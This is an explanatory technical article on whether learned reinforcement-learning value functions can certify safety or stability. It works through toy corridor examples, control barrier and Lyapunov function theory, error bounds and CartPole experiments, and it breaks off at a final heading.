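# Can a learned value function serve as evidence that an agent stays safe?

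## What is a value function, and what would it mean for one to certify safety?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Many of its methods also train a value function, which predicts how much reward the agent will collect from its current situation, or state, onward. Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes, uses similar functions to prove safety. For example, an engineer who wants to prove that a vehicle will never leave the road looks for a function of the vehicle's state whose properties imply this. Such a function is called a safety certificate. Both kinds of function assign each state a number that concerns the future, which is why one might try to read a value function as a safety certificate.

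Using a value function as a safety certificate is attractive because ordinary training produces value functions, while certificates are hard to find. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, observe that plain reinforcement learning gives no formal guarantee that the resulting behaviour is stable or stays within set limits. Certificates do give this guarantee, but constructing one by hand takes intuition and some luck. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, note that the theory of the best-known kind is more than a century old, but general numerical methods for constructing certificates have emerged only in the last decade or so. A value function can sometimes serve as a certificate. Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, proved that for one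 particular reward, and under stated conditions, the best achievable value minus a threshold is a valid certificate.

### A corridor with a pit

Six cells lie in a row, numbered 0 to 5. Cell 0 is a pit and cell 5 is an exit, and a run ends when the agent reaches either one. Cell 1 is a steep slope, where the agent slides into the pit whatever it does. Cells 2, 3 and 4 are level floor, where the agent moves one cell left or right at each step. The agent receives a reward of 1 for entering the exit and no other reward.

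The agent's cell is its state. In general, a state must include enough information that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. A car's state, for example, would have to include its speed as well as its position. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may be fixed ("always go right") or random ("toss a coin"). The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of a reward for each move it is delayed. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it arrives on the next move, 0.9 if it arrives on the second, and 0.81 if it arrives on the third.

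The value function of a policy π is the expected discounted sum of rewards when the agent starts in state s and follows π from then on:

V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward for the first move, r₁ for the next, and E averages over any randomness in the policy or the environment. V* is the same quantity for an agent that acts optimally. A Q-value, Q^π(s, a), is the expected discounted reward after the agent takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards; Q* is its optimal counterpart. For the corridor at γ = 0.9 the values are:

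| | 0 (pit) | 1 (slope) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (exit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V*, acting optimally | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 | 0 |
| V^π, tossing a coin | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Q* of going left | – | 0 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.81 | – |
| Q* of going right | – | 0 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 | – |

The first row takes no more than counting steps to the exit. The coin-tosser's row needs the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the value of its successor s′:

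V^π(s) = E[r + γV^π(s′)]

V* obeys the same equation with a maximum over actions in place of the average over the policy's choices. For the coin-tosser, the version with the average gives V(2) = 0.45·V(3), V(3) = 0.45·V(2) + 0.45·V(4) and V(4) = 0.5 + 0.45·V(3). Solving these three equations gives the numbers in the table. The equation reduces an infinite sum of future rewards to a relation between neighbouring states, and certificates depend on a similar reduction.

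Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses a similar row of cells to show what the discount factor does. At γ = 0 only the state next to the goal has any value, and at γ = 1 a distant reward counts as much as a near one. In the corridor, γ = 1 makes the coin-tosser's values on cells 2, 3 and 4 equal to its chances of reaching the exit rather than the pit, which are 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. At γ = 0.9 the values fall to 0.17, 0.38 and 0.67, because they now also depend on how long the agent takes to reach the exit. Distant events then have little effect on the value, since a reward fifty steps away contributes about half a percent of its size.

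In the table, the pit and the exit both have value 0, since no reward follows either. An agent that paces between cells 3 and 4 forever also has value 0, as does one that walks straight into the pit. A value function summarises reward, so whether it carries any information about safety depends on how the designer connected reward to safety.

### How a critic gets its numbers

Outside toy problems, nobody can solve the Bellman equation exactly, so practitioners train a neural network, called the critic, to approximate the value function. Actor-critic methods use the critic to help train the policy, or actor. When an action turns out better than the critic predicted, training makes that action more likely.

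The usual way to train a critic is temporal-difference (TD) learning. After each move the algorithm compares the critic's old estimate with the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the new state. The gap is the TD error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The algorithm then adjusts V(s) to close a fraction of the gap. Suppose an agent always goes right from cell 2, the critic's estimates all start at zero, and the fraction is one half. On the first run, only the last move produces an error, and V(4) rises to 0.5. On the second run, V(3) moves halfway towards 0.9 × 0.5, reaching 0.225, and V(4) rises to 0.75. On the third run, V(2) rises from zero to about 0.10. Information about the exit spreads back one cell per run, and with enough runs V(2), V(3) and V(4) approach 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

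Two features of this procedure affect how well the critic can serve as evidence. First, the target of each update contains another of the critic's own estimates (this is called bootstrapping), so a small TD error shows only that neighbouring estimates are consistent with each other. Murphy notes that, under suitable conditions, TD learning converges to the right answer when the algorithm stores one number per state, but that it can diverge with neural networks. Some variants also bias the estimates upwards. Second, the algorithm learns only from states that the agent visits. The agent that always goes right from cell 2 never visits the slope. If V(1) had started at 5, it would still be 5 after a million runs, with a TD error of practically zero on every move the agent made.

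Monte Carlo values provide a check that does not depend on the critic. The evaluator starts the policy in a given state many times, adds up the discounted rewards of each run, and averages the totals. For the coin-tosser in cell 3, a run that goes right twice returns 0.9, a run that steps left once before exiting on the right returns 0.73, and half of all runs end in the pit and return 0. The average tends to 0.38. Monte Carlo returns are unbiased samples of the true value but vary a great deal from run to run, whereas TD targets vary less but carry over any errors already in the critic (Bista, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning*). One hundred runs from cell 3 give a standard error of about 0.04, and reducing it to 0.004 takes ten thousand. That is a lot of runs for a single state when a robot can break or a task lasts for hours.

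### From one step to every step

A certificate is a function whose properties can be checked one step at a time but guarantee something about the whole future. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the advantage as replacing a condition on entire trajectories with a condition on individual states.

The kind that bears most directly on safety is the control barrier function. Engineers first developed it for continuous time; Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions*, worked out versions for systems that move in steps and used them to steer a simulated two-legged robot past moving obstacles. Write f(x, u) for the state that follows when the agent takes action u in state x. In the form that Tan and colleagues use, a function h is a control barrier function if, for some constant α greater than 0 and at most 1:

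- h(x) < 0 at every unsafe state x;
- wherever h(x) ≥ 0, some action u gives h(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − α)h(x).

For the corridor, h(x) = x − 2 works. It is negative at the pit, a step right from cell 2, 3 or 4 raises it, and the agent stays at the exit after reaching it. The constant α sets how fast the agent may approach the edge. At α = 1, the next value of h only has to be non-negative. At α = 0.5, the agent may step left from cell 4, which lowers h from 2 to 1, but not from cell 3, which would lower h from 1 to 0.

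The slope example shows why the one-step condition is needed. The function h(x) = x − 1 is negative at the pit and non-negative everywhere else, so it separates unsafe states from the rest. But it fails the one-step condition at cell 1, where it equals 0, because every action from there leads to the pit, where it equals −1. Cell 1 is an irrecoverable state, meaning that it is not yet unsafe but no action can prevent an unsafe state from following. Real systems have many such states. In the race-track example of Wang and colleagues, the region in which a car can still stay on the track shrinks inwards from the boundary as the car's speed rises, since a faster car needs more room to stop or turn.

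Now suppose that the agent starts at a state x₀ with h(x₀) ≥ 0 and at every step takes an action that meets the one-step condition. After one step, h(x₁) ≥ (1 − α)h(x₀), which is at least 0 because neither factor is negative. So the condition applies at x₁ as well, and the same reasoning gives h(x₂) ≥ (1 − α)h(x₁) ≥ 0. Repeating it t times gives

h(x_t) ≥ (1 − α)^t · h(x₀) ≥ 0.

By induction, h is non-negative at every step t, so the agent is never in an unsafe state, where h is negative. The set of states where h is non-negative is forward-invariant, meaning that the system never leaves it once inside. The proof doesn't require simulating a long run or adding up distant consequences, and the guarantee applies equally to every step, whereas discounting gives later rewards less weight.

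The argument also gives a bound on the effect of approximation error. If the one-step inequality can fall short, but never by more than ε at any state, the agent may leave the region h ≥ 0 but cannot leave the larger region h ≥ −ε/α. From any state in that larger region, the next value of h is at least −(1 − α)ε/α − ε, which equals −ε/α. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) contains a theorem of this form for barrier functions that engineers design on a simplified model and carry back to the real system. The guarantee holds if no unsafe state lies in the extra margin, but it requires a known bound on the error, which is hard to get for a trained network.

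Lyapunov functions, the older kind of certificate, prove that a system settles at a target. For a system under a fixed policy π, a Lyapunov function L is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and strictly smaller after each step: L(f(x, π(x))) < L(x). Dawson and colleagues suggest thinking of L as a generalised energy, since a system that keeps losing energy must eventually come to rest. In the corridor, under the policy of always going right, the distance to the exit, L(x) = 5 − x, falls by 1 at each step, from 3 in cell 2 to 0 in cell 5. If the states form a continuum, the decreases could become ever smaller and L could stall above zero, so the standard theorems add a requirement such as continuity, or require each value of L to be at most β times the previous one, for some fixed β < 1. The second option gives L(x_t) ≤ β^t · L(x₀) by the same induction as before, and so gives a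 rate of convergence. *LILAD* (2025), a paper on learning stable models of dynamics, recounts that a system converges exponentially in this way if and only if a suitable Lyapunov function exists.

Every Lyapunov function L supplies a family of barrier functions, one for each level, because once L drops below a level it stays below. In the corridor example, subtracting L from 3 gives 3 − (5 − x) = x − 2, the barrier function from above. A barrier function does not necessarily supply a Lyapunov function, because it allows the agent to wander forever on the safe side without settling at a target. Many tasks do not require the agent to settle.

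### A safe action exists, or the agent takes one

The induction assumed that the agent takes an action meeting the condition at every step. A control barrier function establishes only that such an action exists. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) therefore lists taking such an action as a separate requirement in its safety proposition, alongside the validity of h and a safe starting point. An agent that always walks left through the corridor ends in the pit, even though h(x) = x − 2 is still a valid control barrier function.

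Control theorists have a word for each situation. In the definitions of Wang and colleagues, a set is control-invariant if from every state in it some action leads to a state still in it, and forward-invariant under a given policy if that policy's own action does. To establish the latter, one needs a barrier certificate for the fixed policy, which puts π(x) where the control barrier function had a free choice of u:

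h(f(x, π(x))) ≥ (1 − α)h(x)

Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, define such certificates for neural-network policies, with the sign reversed so that negative values indicate safety. A certificate must satisfy an inequality of this type at every state outside the unsafe set and have safe values at all starting states. Together, these conditions imply that no run of the actual system from a permitted start ever reaches an unsafe state.

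This stronger conclusion is also more fragile because it concerns only one policy. Further training produces a different policy, for which someone has to check the inequality again. A control barrier function does not depend on the policy, so it remains valid after retraining. Changes in the world can invalidate both. Lv and colleagues study obstacles that appear after deployment. If a hole opened at cell 3 of the corridor, x − 2 would be positive on an unsafe state, and the agent that had been provably safe in going right would walk into the hole.

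The same distinction applies to value functions. V* describes what an agent could achieve from a state, and V^π describes what this agent will achieve. At cell 2, V* is 0.81, but V^π is 0 for the agent that always walks left. Which of the two a critic approximates depends on the training algorithm. Q-learning, a widely used method, computes its target using the next action with the highest estimated value, so it approximates the optimal values even when the data come from a poor or exploratory policy. Actor-critic methods mostly estimate the value of the current policy, which keeps changing while the critic learns. Even an exact critic of the optimal values can give a high value to a state where the agent is about to do something disastrous.

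Engineers can also close the gap by adding a safety filter. Wang and colleagues describe it as a monitor that tests each proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the system inside the safe set, and a rule for overriding the agent when an action fails the test. If the system starts inside that set and the filter blocks every action that fails, the system stays safe whatever the agent proposes. It is then enough for a safe action to exist, because the filter ensures that the system takes one.

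### Four meanings of "evidence"

People who call a value function evidence of safety may mean a proof, a statistical bound, a warning signal at run time, or an explanation of what the agent is pursuing. These standards differ enough that a value function can do well by one and badly by another.

A proof has the strictest requirements. The inequality must hold at every state of the safe set, and the function f in it must describe the real system. For the corridor this means checking four cells. A robot's states form a continuum, and Wang and colleagues caution that a function called a certificate may not be efficient to verify. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) treats networks of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is linear on each region of the state space where the same units are active, so a verifier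 can check the regions one by one, though there may be a great many. A single state where the inequality fails can void the proof, as the slope did for x − 1.

Sampling takes far less work. An evaluator can draw states at random and count how often the inequality holds, as Tan and colleagues did with their learned critics. They describe the result as "a statistical argument for safety, rather than a formal proof", and add that a proof is impossible as long as the dynamics are a complete black box. The evaluator can instead run the agent and count failures. If 300 independent runs produce no failures, the evaluator can claim with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1 percent of runs fail, provided that future runs resemble those in the test. But a critic that satisfies the inequality at 99.9 percent of sampled states does not show that the agent is safe on 99.9 percent of runs, because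 the agent's path may lead through the remaining 0.1 percent of states on every run.

A critic works as a warning signal if its estimate drops before trouble arrives and seldom drops otherwise. The estimate need not be accurate, since doubling every value and the alarm threshold would produce the same alarms. Suppose the coin-tosser starts in cell 3 and an alarm sounds when the value falls below 0.2. The alarm sounds at cell 2, when a step to the right can still save the agent. With a threshold of 0.1, it sounds on the slope, too late to be of use. However, a quarter of the runs that trigger the earlier alarm would have reached the exit anyway. A warning signal should therefore be judged by how many failures it catches, how early it catches them, and its rate of false alarms, none of which appears in the definition of a certificate.

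The remaining use is to interpret the agent. An observer who knows nothing about the corridor's reward, and sees the values climb from 0.81 to 0.9 to 1 towards cell 5, might reasonably infer that the agent's training rewarded the exit. This inference is less secure than it seems. Murphy describes potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move, where Φ is any function of the state. This lowers each state's optimal value by Φ(s) without changing the optimal policy. If the designer of the corridor chooses V* itself as Φ, the optimal values become zero in every cell, and the best policy is still to go right. Two agents can thus behave identically while one critic's values rise steadily towards the exit and the other's are the same in every cell. In actor-critic methods, the policy is also commonly a separate network that runs without the critic after training, so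 what the critic represents about a state may have no counterpart in the network that chooses the agent's next action.

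## When is a value function a control barrier function?

If a coin worth 5 lies at the bottom of the corridor's pit, an optimal agent walks left and falls in to collect it. At γ = 0.9, the exact optimal values are 5 on the slope, 4.5 in cell 2, 4.05 in cell 3 and about 3.65 in cell 4, so the slope, where no action can save the agent, has the highest value in the corridor. Subtracting a threshold cannot turn these values into a control barrier function, because any threshold low enough to admit a cell of level floor also admits the slope. Even a critic that learned the values perfectly would have this problem, because the reward is for collecting the coin, not for staying out of the pit.

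### A reward for every safe step

Tan and colleagues start with a reward that depends only on safety. The agent receives 1 for each step that ends in a permitted state and 0 for a step that ends in an unsafe one, which also ends the run. The dynamics are deterministic, meaning the current state and action determine the next state. An agent that maximises this reward postpones the first violation for as long as it can, so the optimal value of a state depends only on how long a violation can be postponed from there.

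At an unsafe state the run is over, so V* = 0. At a safe state some policy avoids violations forever, and the agent collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ). The remaining states are irrecoverable. If even the best play from such a state leads to a violation by the k-th step, the agent collects at most k rewards, worth

1 + γ + … + γ^(k−1) = (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ).

The paper gives this value. The step into the unsafe state earns 0, so the sum should stop one term earlier, but the error is harmless because it only overstates the value of irrecoverable states.

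An irrecoverable state that takes very long to fail is worth almost as much as a safe one. The theorem therefore assumes a bound H on how many steps any irrecoverable state can survive. For a car that brakes too late on a slippery road, H might be a few seconds' worth of steps. With this bound, every irrecoverable state is worth at most (1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ), and every safe state is worth more by at least

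1/(1 − γ) − (1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ) = γ^H/(1 − γ).

The first theorem states that h = V* − R is a control barrier function for any threshold R in this gap (above (1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ) and no higher than 1/(1 − γ)). This function is negative at unsafe states, where V* is 0. Any state where h is non-negative is safe, so some action leads from it to another safe state. All safe states have the same value, so h does not fall under that action, and the one-step condition holds for every α.

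Suppose the agent in the corridor without the coin stays at the exit and keeps collecting its reward of 1 per step. V* is then 0 in the pit and on the slope, and 10 in cells 2 to 5. With R = 5, h = V* − R is −5 in the pit and on the slope, and 5 in the other cells. Unlike the hand-made barrier function x − 2, which grew with distance from the slope, this h is constant over the whole safe set, so even an exact critic of V* can't be used to detect that the agent is nearing the edge until it has gone over.

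### How wrong may the critic be?

A trained critic only approximates V*. Suppose its estimate V is within ε of V* at every state. Safe states then have estimates of at least 1/(1 − γ) − ε, and all other states have estimates of at most (1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ) + ε. A threshold still fits between the two if 2ε is smaller than the gap, which means

ε < γ^H / (2(1 − γ)).

With R between those two bounds, V − R ≥ 0 still implies the state is safe, and some action still leads to a safe state whose estimate is at least R. The barrier condition therefore holds with α = 1. A smaller α, which makes the agent approach the edge more gradually, requires more accuracy because the estimates of two neighbouring safe states can differ by up to 2ε. Tan and colleagues' second theorem allows any α from 2ε/(1/(1 − γ) + ε − R) up to 1.

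With γ = 0.99, a safe state is worth 100. The tolerance depends heavily on H:

| H, longest survival of an irrecoverable state | Value of irrecoverable states, at most | Gap to safe states | Tolerated error ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 9.56 | 90.4 | 45.2 |
| 100 steps | 63.4 | 36.6 | 18.3 |
| 1,000 steps | 99.996 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

For the first row, the paper gives a tolerance of about 47, slightly more than its theorem permits. Tan and colleagues call the bound very permissive, which is true for H = 10, where a critic could be off by 45 percent of the full scale and still yield a valid certificate. For H = 1,000, the critic would need to be accurate to two parts in a hundred thousand, which is too much to expect of a neural network. The tolerance is γ^H/2 as a share of the maximum value, so it depends on how H compares with the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ). Raising γ to 0.999 increases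 the value of safe states to 1,000 and the tolerance for H = 1,000 to 184. But information about a violation must then pass back through many more bootstrapped estimates to reach the states where the agent could still have avoided it.

The permissive figure also applies only at the edge, with a well-placed threshold and α = 1. Tan and colleagues use R = 50 and α = 0.1 in their experiments, which gives a tolerance of about 2.6 by the formula for α. Setting R = 50 also fixes an implicit H, since (1 − 0.99^k)/0.01 passes 50 at k = 69. Even a perfect critic would therefore classify a state as safe if failure were certain but at least 69 steps away.

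The error bound must hold at every state, not just on average. Suppose a critic is exact everywhere except at one irrecoverable state, from which every path ends in a violation. The state's true value is 9, but the critic estimates it at 60. The mean error over a million states is close to zero, yet V − 50 is positive at that state, so an agent that relies on this function may enter it. Training does little to prevent such errors, because a run that stops at the first violation never visits most of the unsafe region. Kushwaha and Biron list as an open problem the conditions under which learned certificates remain valid despite approximation error and a shift in the states the system encounters. The theorem provides one such condition, a uniform error bound, but no way to establish it for a particular network.

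The theorem concerns V*, but actor-critic methods estimate V^π. Suppose a long one-way road ends in a fork, where one branch is safe and the other leads over a cliff, and the policy always takes the cliff branch. Every point on the road is a safe state because the safe branch is available, so V* = 100. With 200 safe steps left before the fall, V^π is 86.6. It drops below 50 when fewer than 69 safe steps remain, and no action on the road can prevent this. V^π − 50 therefore violates the barrier condition even though the critic is exact. The bound H does not help, because it limits only how long the agent can survive after entering an irrecoverable state, and a bad policy can take any length of time to enter one. For an exact V^π, the safe threshold is the maximum, 1/(1 − γ), which a state reaches only if the policy never fails from it, so there is no room for error.

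### Critics on a balancing task

Tan and colleagues tested learned critics on CartPole, a standard simulated task in which a cart moves left or right along a track to keep a hinged pole upright. The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. A state is unsafe if the cart is at least 2.4 units from the centre or the pole leans by at least 12 degrees. They used Q-learning to train a neural network, called a deep Q-network (DQN), for two million steps, and took the highest Q-value in each state as that state's V. They ran each version with five random seeds.

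The paper defines two measures for judging the result. Validity is the share of sampled states at which h meets both barrier conditions with α = 0.1. Coverage is the share at which h is non-negative. Both are needed, because a function that is negative everywhere meets both conditions but treats no state as safe, while coverage also rises when a critic classes unsafe states as safe. The aim is as much coverage as possible at full validity.

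The plain network's policy did well by the usual standard, with an average return of 493 out of a possible 500, but its critic met the barrier conditions at only 48 percent of states.

| | Plain critic | Bounded critic | Supervised critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return of the trained policy (maximum 500) | 493 | 500 | 465 |
| Mean TD error | 2.43 | 2.09 | 0.96 |
| Validity | 48% | 75% | 60% |
| Coverage | 77% | 48% | 60% |

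The 48 percent figure makes the plain critic look better than it is, because either condition can fail only where h is non-negative. If both measures come from comparable samples of states, the 52 percent of states where a condition fails all lie within the 77 percent that the critic classified as safe, so roughly two thirds of its supposed safe set violates a condition. For the bounded critic, the share is still about half.

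The bounded critic passes its raw output through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to the interval from 0 to 1, and multiplies the result by 100, which keeps its values within the possible range of 0 to 100. Tan and colleagues suggest that this stabilises training by making the regression problem more like classification. They use the raw output as the barrier function, and it is positive exactly where V exceeds 50. Their lemma is meant to show that this change of scale preserves the barrier property, but it requires w(x) − w(y) ≥ C(x − y) for all x and y. Swapping x and y gives the opposite inequality, so the two sides must be equal. Only straight-line rescalings meet that condition, and the sigmoid's inverse isn't one. The property is still preserved at least for α = 1, because the safe set is the same on both scales, and the experiment measures validity directly on the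 raw output.

Supervision adds a second training signal. The designer knows which states are unsafe and that their value is 0, so the algorithm can sample these states, including ones no run could reach, and push the critic's estimates for them towards 0. This trains the critic on the region that TD learning misses because of early termination. The two changes worked best together, and critics trained with both reached a validity of about 100 percent. Starting training runs from a wide variety of states mainly increased coverage.

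Neither return nor TD error revealed these differences. The supervised critic had less than half the TD error of the bounded one but lower validity, and its policy had the lowest return of the three. Tan and colleagues measured TD error at 10,000 points spread evenly over the state space, so the failure didn't come from testing only familiar states. A critic that outputs 100 everywhere has zero TD error on every step except one that ends the run, since 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, yet V − 50 is positive on the entire unsafe set. Return can miss such errors too, because the policy only needs to pick the better of two pushes, and adding the same amount to both Q-values in a state doesn't change which one it picks. A policy that keeps the pole nearly upright also rarely reaches states where the pole is about to fall, so its return barely tests the critic's values there.

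Tan and colleagues tested how well each critic could restrain another policy. They let a random policy push the cart, but whenever it chose a push with a Q-value below R, they substituted the push with the highest Q-value. Critics with higher validity kept the pole up longer, but some violations still occurred over 100 runs even with the best critic. The researchers attribute these violations to having checked validity only by sampling.

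Tan and colleagues repeated this part of the experiment on three simulated walking robots, training the critics on existing recordings whose rewards they replaced with the safe-step reward. Without a critic, a random policy rarely lasted more than 30 steps. In two of the three tasks, the critic trained on recordings of random behaviour protected this policy better than critics trained on expert or mixed recordings. This is probably because random actions lead into states that experts avoid, so a critic trained on experts has seen few of them. For these robots, they reported only survival time and left formal verification to future work.

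### How large must the penalty be?

The safe-step reward ignores the agent's task. Designers more often keep the task reward and subtract a penalty p for failure, hoping that it is large enough. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) calls a value function safe if all its optimal policies avoid failure wherever failure is avoidable and are the best among the policies that do so. The paper proved that for deterministic systems, under mild assumptions on the dynamics, some finite penalty always produces a safe value function, and every larger penalty does too.

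If the coin is moved to the top of the slope, an agent that goes left collects 5 on stepping from cell 2 to cell 1 and receives a penalty of p when it then falls into the pit. At γ = 0.9, going left from cell 2 is worth 5 − 0.9p, and going right is worth 0.81 as before. The optimal agent turns right once p exceeds 4.66. If the slope is lengthened so that the slide takes 20 moves, the penalty's weight falls to 0.9^20, and the agent turns right only if p exceeds about 34. For a slide of 50 moves, p must exceed about 813. A penalty that looks severe may therefore have no effect on behaviour if failure comes long after the decision that made it inevitable.

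A general bound follows from the same reasoning, though a crude one. Let task rewards lie between 0 and r_max. A policy that steps from a safe state into an irrecoverable one earns at most r_max/(1 − γ) and pays the penalty with a weight of at least γ^H. Staying safe earns at least 0. So any p above

r_max / ((1 − γ)γ^H)

is enough. For the short slope this gives 55.6, twelve times what the corridor actually needs. Massiani and colleagues note that designers often cannot compute the minimum penalty, so a safe overestimate may be the best available. A penalty of this size also has a second effect: every irrecoverable state gets a negative value, while every safe state keeps a value of at least 0. If the unsafe states themselves count as −p, the penalised value function is then a control barrier function with α = 1 and a threshold of zero. The factor γ^H appears here for the same reason as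 in the theorem for the safe-step reward, and Tan, Acero and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Value Functions*, a retitled version of the barrier-function paper, present their reward as an application of the earlier principle.

With a smaller penalty, the value function can be safe in Massiani and colleagues' sense even if no threshold separates the states. Safety then depends on how the value function ranks actions. At p = 5, going right from cell 2 beats going left by 0.81 to 0.5, so errors of 0.16 in opposite directions would reverse the choice. At p = 50, going left is worth −40, and the critic could be off by 20 on both actions without reversing it. In this example, a larger penalty makes the choice more tolerant of error. Massiani and colleagues leave approximation error out of their proofs, but they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, because a very large one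 can discourage exploration and make the problem numerically ill-conditioned. Which effect matters more for a given network has to be tested. They cite a benchmark on Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks, in which penalty methods found policies that respected the constraints and outperformed algorithms built for constrained problems.

### Replacing the sum by the worst moment

Both approaches so far have to contend with discounting, which makes distant failures nearly invisible. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, avoids the difficulty by not adding up rewards at all. The designer supplies a safety margin m(x), which is negative at unsafe states and positive elsewhere, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The value of a state is the lowest margin that the agent will ever encounter if it acts so as to make that lowest margin as high as possible:

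W(x) = max over action sequences of min over t of m(x_t).

This function has its own version of the Bellman equation:

W(x) = min{ m(x), max over u of W(f(x, u)) }.

The worst margin from now on, W(x), is the smaller of the present margin, m(x), and the worst margin after the best next action. He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, recall that W is a control barrier function and that its safe set is the largest possible. The two conditions for a control barrier function follow from the equation for W. W(x) is never above m(x), so it is negative at unsafe states. W(x) is also never above the value of W after the best action, so taking that action keeps W from falling.

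For the corridor, let m(x) = x − 0.5. Then W is −0.5 in the pit and on the slope, and equals m in cells 2 to 5, rising from 1.5 to 4.5. If the slope were a thousand cells long, W would still be −0.5 on all of them, whereas the safe-step reward would give the top cell almost the same value as level floor. Because W rises across the safe set, it also shows how much room the agent has left.

However, W is harder to learn, partly because its equation has more than one solution. In the corridor, the equation also holds if cells 2 to 5 share any value between −0.5 and 1.5 and the other two cells have the value −0.5. He and colleagues proved that every solution with a non-empty safe set is a valid certificate, so learning the wrong one of these reduces the number of states certified as safe but does not invalidate the certificate. Their training objective includes a term that favours the solution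 with the largest safe set. More seriously, without a discount factor, most reinforcement learning algorithms that use neural networks are not guaranteed to converge to any solution.

One remedy is to put a discount back in. Fisac and colleagues proposed a form in 2019 that mixes the present margin with the undiscounted rule:

W(x) = (1 − γ)m(x) + γ·min{ m(x), max over u of W(f(x, u)) }.

When γ is below 1, repeated updates of this equation converge to a single solution, which approaches the true W as γ approaches 1. For any fixed γ below 1, however, the solution can again give a positive value to a state from which failure is unavoidable. Suppose every cell on a slope has a margin of 0.5, and the slope ends in a pit with a margin of −0.5. The discounted value k steps above the pit is 0.5 − γ^k, which becomes positive at k = 7 for γ = 0.9 and at k = 69 for γ = 0.99. The safe-step reward with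 a threshold of 50 also began to miss a coming failure at 69 steps. Safe states keep non-negative values under the discounted rule, so its only sign errors are unsafe states with non-negative values.

### Scoring actions without a model

To use a barrier function h, an agent in state x needs the dynamics f to compute h(f(x, u)), the value after action u. Q-values avoid this because they take the action as an input. *State-Action Control Barrier Functions* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to certificates. A state-action barrier function G(x, u) comes with a set S of permitted states. If positive numbers stand for safety, every state in S has some action with G ≥ 0, and every action with G ≥ 0 leads to a state in S. An agent that starts in S and takes only such actions therefore never leaves S. In the corridor, G can be the smaller of the present margin and W after the action,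 which gives −0.5 for going left from cell 2 and 1.5 for going right.

In the 2025 paper, He and colleagues compare three ways of learning such a function from recorded transitions without fitting a model of the system. The first, reinforcement learning on the reachability equation, needs no prior knowledge but has no formal guarantee, because the learning error may in principle grow without bound. The second assumes a controller, such as an emergency-braking routine, that already keeps the system safe from some set of starting states and brings it to a known safe region within a fixed number of steps. The third assumes the engineer already has a valid barrier function and lacks only the model needed to apply it, so ordinary supervised learning can produce G.

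For the second and third ways, they worked out how much caution a given error requires. In the third case, suppose the learned function is within ε of the true one at every state and action, and the original barrier function satisfies its one-step condition with constant α even outside the safe set, so that the system can return after a small excursion. Safety then holds if the designer tightens the original constraint by 2(1 − α)ε/α and relaxes the test on actions by (2 − α)ε/α. Without the relaxation, the error might leave the agent with no admissible action. If the margin is a distance and the learned function is accurate to 5 centimetres, the agent must keep an extra 10 centimetres from every obstacle at α = 0.5 and an extra 90 at α = 0.1. The required distance grows without limit as α approaches 0. The reachability value falls in this limiting case because nothing requires it to recover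 outside the safe set, so the analysis cannot guarantee safety for the version learned by reinforcement learning.

Methods that work without a model therefore still rely on assumptions. *V-OCBF*, a 2026 method that learns a neural barrier function entirely from recorded demonstrations, also needs no access to the dynamics, but any such method has to extrapolate from the transitions in its data to states and actions that the data lack. The guarantee in He and colleagues' analysis depends on a safe controller or a valid barrier function that existed before learning began, as well as a bound on the error at every state and action.

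## When does a value function prove that a system is stable?

A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at its target. To see when a value function can do this, it is easier to count costs than rewards. Let c(x) be the cost of the step that a fixed policy takes in state x, with c zero at the target and positive everywhere else. The value, or cost-to-go, is then the discounted sum of future costs,

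J(x₀) = c(x₀) + γc(x₁) + γ²c(x₂) + …,

and low values are good. Without discounting, the Bellman equation is J(x) = c(x) + J(x′), so

J(x′) − J(x) = −c(x).

The value J falls at each step by the cost of that step. It is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, so it is a Lyapunov function. Suppose the agent in the corridor always goes right and incurs a cost of 1 per move until it reaches the exit. Its cost-to-go is then the distance to the exit, 5 − x, which is the Lyapunov function used earlier. This argument requires J to be finite. An agent that paces between cells 3 and 4 forever has an infinite cost-to-go, and most of the proof that an agent settles consists of showing that the sum of its costs is finite.

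Discounting can make the sum finite even if the agent never settles. At γ = 0.9, the pacing agent's value is 10. The Bellman equation becomes J(x) = c(x) + γJ(x′), which gives

J(x′) − J(x) = −[c(x) − (1 − γ)J(x)]/γ.

The value now falls exactly when the immediate cost exceeds (1 − γ) times the value. That product is a weighted average of present and future costs, since the weights 1 − γ, (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to 1. For the pacing agent, the immediate cost and this average are both 1, so the value stays at 10.

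### An exact value for a diverging system

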